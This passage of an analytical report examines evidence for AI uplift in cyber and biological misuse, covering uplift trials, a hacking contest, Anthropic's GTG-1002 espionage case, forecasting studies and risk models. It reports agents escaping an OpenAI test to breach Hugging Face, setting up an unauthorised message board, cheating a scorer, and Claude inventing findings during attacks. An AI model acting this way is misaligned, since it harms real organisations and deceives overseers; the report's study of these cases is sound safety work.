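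RAND's two studies cannot separate these causes because they cover only two of the four combinations: people with older chatbots, and newer models working as agents. Neither tested older models as agents or people with newer chatbots. Running the older 2025 models as agents on the same challenges might cost tens of dollars, if their developers still offered them. If those agents succeeded, the trial's null result would mainly reflect the difficulty of working through a chatbot. If they failed, the newer models would more likely explain the difference between the studies. The result would also affect how much weight to give other trials that offered people only chatbots, such as Active Site's.

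### A contest held during the same months

In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid, with 36 challenges in nine fields. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Of the AI teams, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

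The AI teams did much better on average, but the contest cannot show how much of the difference came from AI. Nobody assigned teams at random, although the briefing calls the contest a controlled comparison. Teams that entered with a working agent may have had more money, time or experience than the average human team, and the human teams may have included many beginners who soon gave up. The company also recommends more training in AI and security, which it sells.

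*AI In Cybersecurity Education*, a 2026 study of a contest in which participants used language models, points out that the hidden strings a team submits cannot show whether it succeeded because of the model or because of human steering. To tell which, researchers would need a record of what each team did.

Hack The Box's headline ratio for the average advantage of AI teams over human teams is 3.2. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the ratio is 1.7, with AI teams solving 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%. The lower ratio is partly due to excluding teams that solved nothing, which made up more than half of the human teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams. Including them raises the ratio to about 2.7.

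The rest probably arises because Hack The Box calculates the ratio of AI to human success rates for each challenge and then takes the mean, so a challenge that almost no human team solved counts as much as one that many solved. Suppose the success rates are 50% for AI teams and 25% for human teams on one challenge, and 5% and 1% on another. The ratios are 2 and 5, with a mean of 3.5, but the AI teams solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team as the human teams. Both calculations are valid, but analysts should not use the larger figure as the risk ratio for a typical attack.

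### Did weak or strong teams gain more?

The press drew opposite conclusions from NeuroGrid. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage in challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's headline was *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

AI may have helped weaker teams more with solving challenges and stronger teams more with speed. The AI teams' advantage in challenges solved fell from 3.2 among all teams to 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top 5%, while their advantage in speed rose from 1.4 times to 2.9 and 4.1 times across the same groups. A press release from Hack The Box says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges, but that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

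The accounts still differ on overall speed. The briefing reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, whereas Help Net Security reports that they were marginally slower on average. The briefing compares median times for each challenge, and comparing means could give a different result if a few AI teams took very long. Comparing only successful teams also has the problem described earlier, since some slow teams may finish with AI when they would otherwise have failed.

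If an attacker has plenty of time, success matters more than speed. On success, NeuroGrid's results seem consistent with RAND's tentative finding that novices gained more, but contest rank is a poor measure of skill. RAND's tiers described the participants themselves, whereas NeuroGrid teams earned their rank partly through their agents, so a beginner with an excellent agent would count as elite.

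The gap among top teams also narrowed partly because scores were capped. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, which left little room for a large advantage. The top 5% is also a small sample, with only six AI teams if Hack The Box applied the cut-off to each group separately.

NeuroGrid is more useful as evidence that agents were already capable in late 2025. Its AI teams worked during the same months that RAND's participants struggled with chatbots, and at least one team solved 32 professional-grade challenges. This is another reason to doubt that newer models alone explain the results of RAND's re-test. However, the NeuroGrid teams had three days, and their members may have known far more about security than RAND's novices.

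### How a null result expires

RAND's trial found no clear uplift for particular people using particular chatbots for eight hours. The finding may no longer hold if any of these conditions changes, and the models change fastest. The trial used models available in August 2025, and RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. The re-test shows what AI could do in April 2026, so the null result was already out of date for public models when RAND published it.

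AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about fourfold between August 2025 and the end of May 2026. If the trial had found that models could not complete a task, the finding would still have been true at publication only if the task was at least four times as long as the tasks models could complete in August 2025. This calculation is rough, because AISI calls these time horizons inexact predictors. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

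A null result can also become outdated without a new model if someone builds a better tool around an existing model. A finding of substantial uplift lasts longer, because a later model can usually help at least as much unless its developer strengthens the safeguards. Developers should therefore rely less on old null results than on old positive ones. A safety case that used RAND's trial to argue that non-experts could not complete such attacks would have had to be withdrawn within months.

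A similar caution applies to biology trials. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reanalyse conversations from the Active Site trial and find that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, whereas 2026 models recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method. The better advice removes one possible reason novices failed, but it doesn't prove that they would now succeed in the lab.

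The control group's results stay useful longer, until people without AI become better at the exercises than they were in 2025. Evaluators can run each new model on the same challenges within days and compare it with that group, as RAND effectively did. They can also use participants' partial progress to judge how close the AI group came to finishing, since a group stuck at one step could succeed once a model can do that step.

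The re-test leaves less for the existing exercises to measure. Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include active defenders, who may also use AI, even though such tests cost much more and depend on how good the defenders are. Human trials with defenders would still be useful if participants supervised agents instead of consulting chatbots. A control group would work without AI, and in a third arm the agents would run alone. The comparison would show whether a novice adds anything to an agent, such as by choosing a target or noticing that it is stuck, or whether the agent's score alone is a good estimate of what the novice could do with it.

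## What observed misuse and incidents show

Real attackers face defenders and unwilling targets, which most exercises leave out, so their attacks can show whether models do in practice what tests suggest they can. But an attack has no control group, so it is better evidence of what a model did than of how much it added to what the attacker could do without it.

### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

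In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

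| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets |
| Studying the targets | Nearly all of it | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Authorised access to sensitive systems |
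| Taking data | Extracted the data and sorted it by value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | All of it | None |

Anthropic gives two examples in which the human steps were short. Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. Claude worked for two to six hours to copy a database, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. People supplied roughly 3% to 5% of the working time, less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic estimates they contributed to the whole campaign.

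These shares measure labour rather than uplift. The group was well resourced, and its own staff could perhaps have done much of Claude's work, though more slowly. The shares also don't show how much the attacks depended on the few minutes of human judgement, because the attackers never let Claude choose the targets and approve its own attacks.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything. CTF scores don't reflect this extra work because a computer checks each answer automatically and rejects wrong ones immediately. Evaluators could measure the problem by counting a model's false claims of success as well as its true ones.

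### What the tests of that time had shown

Test results from the same period look less alarming than the campaign. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, could reliably complete only short tasks, and even the later Opus 4.6 never got all the way through AISI's simulated company network. RAND's trial, which began the same month, found little clear uplift on complete attacks.

The campaign is consistent with these results because the conditions were different. GTG-1002's operators were professionals who used agents, whereas RAND's participants were below expert level and used chatbots. The operators also approved each major stage, so Claude never had to complete the whole chain alone, which models must do on AISI's range. Nor did the attackers need to succeed against every target. If "a handful" means five, they succeeded against one in six, which would be a poor benchmark score but was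 enough for espionage. A model's failure to finish a range by itself is therefore weak evidence that it cannot help skilled people carry out a real attack.

Anthropic says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It expected further growth but was struck by how quickly attackers used those capabilities at scale. The tests indicated that capabilities were growing, but they could not show how soon a capable group would build the software needed to exploit them.

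Outsiders had few ways to check Anthropic's account. The 2025 report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. Anthropic bases its estimate of Claude's share on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. A rate of several operations per second is good evidence that software was issuing the commands, but weaker evidence about who made the important decisions.

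### Which phases attackers use models for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view of what attackers want from a model than a single campaign can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The table compares some of these counts with the shares of attack cost that Google DeepMind's experts estimated when choosing bottlenecks to test.

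| Activity | Accounts that used Claude for it | Nearest phase in DeepMind's estimates (average share of cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Evading defences | 84% | No separate phase |
| Developing tools, mainly malicious software | 69% | Preparing the malicious software (36%) |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% | Stealing the data or doing the damage (18%) |
| Moving through a network after getting in | 6.5% | No separate phase |

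The two sources match most closely on preparation, which DeepMind estimates is the most expensive phase. The high count for evasion supports Flynn and colleagues' observation that cyber tests often overlook how attackers stay hidden.

However, usage counts are a poor measure of where the bottleneck lies. People may ask a model for help with whatever it does well or doesn't refuse. The catalogue also classifies some software by what it does, so a request to write a program that collects data could count as collection even though the attacker is still preparing.

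The low figure for movement through a network has a similar problem, because many attackers never get that far. Suppose only 80 of the 832 account holders got inside a network. The 54 who used Claude to move through one would then be about two-thirds of those who had the chance. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models less in the later stages of an attack, but they can't establish this without knowing how many attackers reached those stages.

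The sample is also selective, since it includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so they measure how worrying a case looks to Anthropic, not an attack's chance of success.

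GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in its software, which linked the steps together. Counts by phase are therefore weak evidence about long attacks, as are single-task cyber scores.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. This division of labour resembled that in GTG-1002, but Anthropic now found it among criminals and political activists as well as states. In one theft, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A Russian espionage group used agents to keep rebuilding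 its software whenever security products detected it, so some attackers already use models against active defences.

The cases support the claim that people with some skill can now do the work of a larger team. They do not support Anthropic's stronger conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates, but both were studying computing and one had interned at a security company. A criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days had broken into hotel-booking platforms before. The activist who attacked European political parties and media worked alone, but one case is not enough to tell whether AI enabled a novice or made a capable programmer faster.

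The attackers in these cyber cases used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, not its strongest models. AISI's most alarming results of spring 2026 came from Mythos Preview, which was not available to the general public. Observed misuse therefore lags behind the most advanced test results, partly because developers restrict access to the models that produce them.

### When the test itself reaches real systems

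In July 2026, models that had escaped from an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that model was running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and nobody had told it to attack a real company.

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the behavior of agents that were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. The agents had set up a message board without permission. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the board, and that they found a general way to cheat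 within four hours.

Most agents then had the correct answer but kept going because they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores, and nobody could have learned from those scores what the agents could do to a real company.

The incident is strong evidence of capability. The agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in working systems that nobody had prepared for an exercise. They also expanded their intrusion into Hugging Face over several days, sustaining an attack on a real company for longer than most tests last.

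No malicious person took part in the incident, so it is not evidence of uplift to one. To get the same help, an attacker would need a similar model, a way around its safeguards, a lot of computing power and the ability to direct the agents at a chosen target. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, but it is a reason not to assume that a customer could have done the same. This protection may not last, because OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon, and someone running an open model can remove its safeguards.

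The agents' goal also differed from an attacker's. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). A criminal would want the model to act less cautiously, but might also find it hard to keep a large group of agents working on the crime, because OpenAI's agents sometimes interfered with one another's work.

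Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April. As at OpenAI, the models were taking part in an exercise, so the breaches show what models can do to real systems but not how much the models would help a human attacker.

A practice network is harmless only while the model stays inside it. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators reduce its safeguards, give it more computing power and set harder tasks, all of which make an escape more likely or more serious. Evaluators need hard tasks because models now solve most of the easier ones, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible and took greater risks the longer they tried. Evaluators could give models a clear way to report that a task is impossible, and reward them for using it honestly.

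Evaluators also need to notice when a test stops being safe. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Calling a cyber test harmless assumes that its isolation and monitoring work, so evaluators should test those too.

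### Has AI contributed to a biological attack?

There appears to be no confirmed public case in which AI helped cause biological harm. The head of MI5, Britain's security service, called this kind of misuse "not yet realised" in an October 2026 speech reported in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own.

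The closest public case to a near-miss is an alleged plot that Indian police investigated in 2025. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, relaying reporting by the Guardian, says a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about producing a toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped. The allegations show at most that suspects may consult a model, and they could have done so for convenience when the same information was available elsewhere.

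Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons after an update in summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step instructions. Asking does not show that a user tried to make a weapon or poison, and even accurate instructions would leave the user with the laboratory work that stopped most novices in the Active Site trial.

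Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases involving viruses or toxins in more detail, but Anthropic does not claim the researchers meant harm. They were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and their work could have served medicine or weapons. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models mostly gave clerical support with data analysis and study design. In another, its stronger Opus 5 model drafted a complete research grant application in about an hour.

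These cases matter for choosing proxy tests because they involve trained people with laboratories, whom no published trial appears to have tested at the bench. The case studies don't measure how much Claude added to these people's laboratory work. Anthropic designed its biological safety classifier mainly to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, so the classifier let through most of the work on the two toxin projects. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

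Some experts take the lack of known attacks as a sign that current chatbots have changed little. Enikos's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy as calling the chatbots' net effect on biological risk relatively limited. He may be right, but the lack of known attacks is weak evidence because biological attacks were rare before AI.

Suppose the world could expect one serious biological attack every ten years without AI, and AI doubled that rate. The chance of seeing no attack in three years would be 74% without AI and 55% with it. If someone initially thought the two rates equally likely, three years without an attack would still leave them giving the doubled rate a 43% chance. This calculation assumes that every attack becomes public, but failed attempts may remain secret. A project that began with a model's help in 2025 also might not be finished.

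### Who decides what becomes public

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies describing misuse of their own products. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how common such attacks are. Anthropic also suggests that GTG-1002 reflects how attackers use other companies' models. This is plausible, but the case cannot confirm it because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer.

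Companies have reason to publish reports of attacks they disrupted, because these show that they are watching for misuse and can support their case for stronger rules or for restricting access to their models. They also have reason to stay silent about attacks they missed, which are embarrassing. The Wall Street Journal investigation found that OpenAI blocked the accounts of some users who had asked about spreading pathogens or making toxins, but did not tell the police, which no US law required it to do.

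How much outside investigators can help depends on what they are allowed to examine. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the team to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had first used the message board in May. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in its report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

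### What would have happened without the model

Better disclosure would still not show what an attacker would have achieved without AI. Suppose a model raises attackers' chance of success from 10% to 15% and hinders none of them. Of 100 attackers who use it, 15 succeed, and 10 of those would have succeeded anyway. The model is responsible for a third of the successes, but an investigator who studies one of the 15 attacks in detail may be unable to tell whether it would have succeeded without the model. States carried out espionage like GTG-1002's long before they had AI, so without it the group would most likely have run a smaller or slower campaign, but Anthropic's figures don't show how much smaller or slower.

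The right comparison may also be with another model rather than with no model. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a service used by virologists took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. AI as a whole could then help these users a great deal while Claude's marginal risk stayed small, because losing access to Claude would hinder them little.

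Bans could provide a rough test of whether a model helps attackers. If a group carried out far fewer attacks after losing access, and similar groups that kept access did not slow down, the model had probably been helping. But the operator of that virology service regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and a developer usually loses sight of people who move elsewhere. Governments or security companies that track the same groups through their victims would have to supply the attack counts.

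## How experts and developers turn test results into judgements of risk

No proxy test measures how much harm a model would cause, so someone has to judge how far a result should change the estimate of risk. Researchers used the Active Site trial to check this kind of judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before they knew it. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

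### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

The forecasters estimated what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

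Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices in both groups would do. Chance could explain the overall error for the control group, because five successes in 76 are compatible with a true completion rate of up to about 15%. Chance is a poor explanation for the error in the AI group, where the forecast was 27% but four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%.

The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the trial's results, but the evidence that they were better than the experts is weak. When Parry and colleagues compared them with all the experts together, the difference was not statistically significant for either group of novices (p = 0.73 for the control group and 0.24 for the AI group). The difference between the virologists' forecasts for the AI group and everyone else's was closer to significance (p = 0.065). The three groups of forecasters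 kept the same order in more than three-quarters of random resamples, so the order probably doesn't depend on which forecasters happened to take part. But they were all predicting the same trial, and one trial cannot show that superforecasters are generally better at this.

The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists made the largest errors in percentage points, but their medians imply the smallest risk ratio and the closest to the actual one. The trial's interval for the ratio ran up to 2.6, so it does not rule out any of the ratios these forecasts imply. Since the product model uses this ratio, the trial was a weaker test of the forecasters' views about uplift than their large errors suggest.

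### From the laboratory step to an outbreak

The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately disagreed almost as widely about the risk of an outbreak. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Much of the disagreement about an outbreak must therefore be about something other than novices' success in the laboratory.

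Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count 26 lowered them, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if the repeat showed no uplift, 0.7% if 5% of the control group and 25% of the AI group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

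These answers give only a rough idea of how much the forecasters thought the step mattered, because a group's medians need not match what any one person believes. Suppose a share *s* of the outbreak risk is proportional to novices' success at these tasks, and the rest does not depend on it. A fivefold rise in success then multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4*s*. The median forecast rose 2.3-fold, so *s* is about a third. The same calculation for a tenfold rise in success puts *s* at 37%. The remaining risk, about two-thirds, would come from accidents, states and people who already have the skills.

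Experts in an earlier survey gave much more weight to a written test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live human virus. The second condition is far closer to an attack, so it should imply a larger risk. The difference between the two medians may be noise, but the experts apparently did not treat the written test as a weak proxy for the laboratory skill.

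Most of these participants thought AI would not match the best team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Yet when the Institute surveyed forecasters about the Active Site trial later that year, the median risk estimate was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. This does not prove inconsistency, because the two surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions of the outcome. The earlier participants may also have assumed that by the time a model was this good at virology, AI would have advanced in many other ways. A developer should not assume that risk has risen fivefold just because a model has met the condition that experts once linked to such a rise.

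### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

A single overall probability hides the reasons for it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research non-profit SaferAI, proposes a more explicit procedure. Analysts choose an attack scenario, divide it into parts and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then choose indicators, such as benchmarks, and ask experts how a given score would change each estimate. A computer combines the answers by drawing many random values from each expert's stated range.

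The aim is to turn test results into a claim about harm that a regulator can use, such as a 90% probability that annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model passes a certain score. The US aviation regulator already sets limits of this kind, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong. If a model of cyber risk predicts ten times as much damage and no increase appears in the records, the people who built it have to explain why.

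The least reliable part of the process is the expert's translation of a score into a probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested this translation for one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has already broken into a large company develops and deploys malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts considered five capture-the-flag tasks that had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve.

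The experts estimated 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly the whole benchmark. These estimates come from only five people, because two of the seven experts who finished had misunderstood the question.

These five had worked in two separate discussion groups. For the fourth task, which had taken people about four hours, the three experts in one group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while both in the other gave 33%. The first group thought the model would more than double the criminals' chance of success. They reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such tasks would help them a lot. The second group thought the model would raise the chance by about a third, because they believed real malicious software involves many connected problems that isolated exercises leave out.

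Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but not between the groups. Before the discussion, estimates in the more worried group ranged from 40% to 60%. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five. The same caution applies to the outbreak forecasts, which also converged after the forecasters saw one another's answers.

Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and what it means in the real world. They conclude that more capture-the-flag tests would not reduce this gap, and recommend tests that measure the misuse step directly, such as uplift trials.

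### Nine models of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extends the method to nine complete scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In each, the expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The product model gives the chance of success.

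A full set of estimates takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model prompted to imitate five different experts.

On the one scenario that the human and simulated experts both covered, their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

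AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

Phishing had the largest increase, although neither benchmark in the study tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts cited background knowledge about models writing personalised emails. That may be a sound reason, but it means the benchmark score contributed little to the estimate it was supposed to support.

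The models also omit any response by defenders and assume that attackers can get around every safeguard. SaferAI advises against using the numbers for decisions. The numbers are more useful for finding where experts disagree, and so which test is most worth running next.

### A model of biological risk, step by step

GovAI builds a similar model for a narrow threat, an individual or very small group causing an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its AI scenario depends on two proxy results. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI must add ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a human virus. In a planning trial, the graduates' plans must score an average of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale.

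Mid-2025 models almost certainly did not meet the laboratory condition, because the Active Site trial ruled out a gain of more than about seven points on easier work. The teams in RAND's planning study averaged about 3.5 on the same scale.

The calculation starts with the number of people of each kind, how many could make the virus, and how many would try. The table shows GovAI's central estimates, with the values for the AI scenario after the arrow.

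| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| People per million who would try each year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

GovAI estimates that the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, after allowing for those whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop. Assuming a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, it estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk rises about sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, because the newly capable are less likely to try than the biologists.

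GovAI then assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. In its simulations, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to roughly $100 billion, the amount OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm.

The greatest uncertainty is about intent. GovAI's range for the biologists runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold difference, and no test of an AI model can narrow it. The table also assumes that AI doubles the share of other people who would try. A rough recalculation suggests that without this assumption the risk would rise four- or fivefold instead of sevenfold.

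Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates imply an increase from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, a harm valued at about $53 billion. The same two test results would therefore imply severe harm on GovAI's figures but not on the reviewers'.

Whether analysts report the median or the mean may matter even more. GovAI's 90% interval for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. The central figure of 14,000 appears to be the median, since it is near the middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale. If the distribution has the skewed shape typical of multiplying uncertain estimates, its mean is about four times as high, because a small chance of a very large epidemic adds a lot to the average. Using means would put both GovAI's estimate and the reviewers' well above $100 billion.

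### What developers have decided

Developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for expected harm. For example, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that one part makes the model harder to misuse and the other makes its parameters harder to steal. Anthropic began preparing both before it had a model that required them.

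Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The evidence included benchmarks and the trial of written plans, in which Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's limit. Anthropic had not found that the model could help a novice build a weapon. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and, as Ho and Berg quote it, said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy allows it to release a model under stricter protections even when it is not sure the model needs them.

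In a comment on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader questions the difference between a model reaching the threshold and being treated as if it had. The distinction makes little difference to users while the protections are in place. It matters later because a company can withdraw a precaution more easily than a measure its own rules require.

By 2026, Anthropic was using separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published that June, it judged that the CB-1 threshold was met but CB-2 was not. It added protections in response to both.

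The evidence about novel weapons is harder to interpret because few proxy tests closely resemble developing one. Anthropic's planning trial with the earlier Mythos Preview tested only written plans. CSIS describes a closer, benign test from August 2026, in which researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is better evidence of what AI adds for a skilled laboratory than for a novice.

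The two main levels in OpenAI's framework are High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. In 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. This was a forecast based on rising test results, not a finding that novices had succeeded.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution. That August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and in September it classified the model as Critical. Astra's published tests include attacks on real software, which demonstrate part of the dangerous ability itself, something the biological tests cannot do. It is still unclear how far the results extend to well-defended organisations.

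### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

If a threshold is defined by a complete attack, a developer needs evidence about every necessary step to show that a model has crossed it, but can argue that it has not by pointing to one step that remains difficult or untested. Since nobody can test the whole attack, a developer acting in good faith could keep concluding that the model has not crossed the threshold until an incident shows that it has.

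The speed of AI progress is another reason to act early. AI matched the best virologists on a written test at least five years sooner than experts had predicted, and safeguards take time to build.

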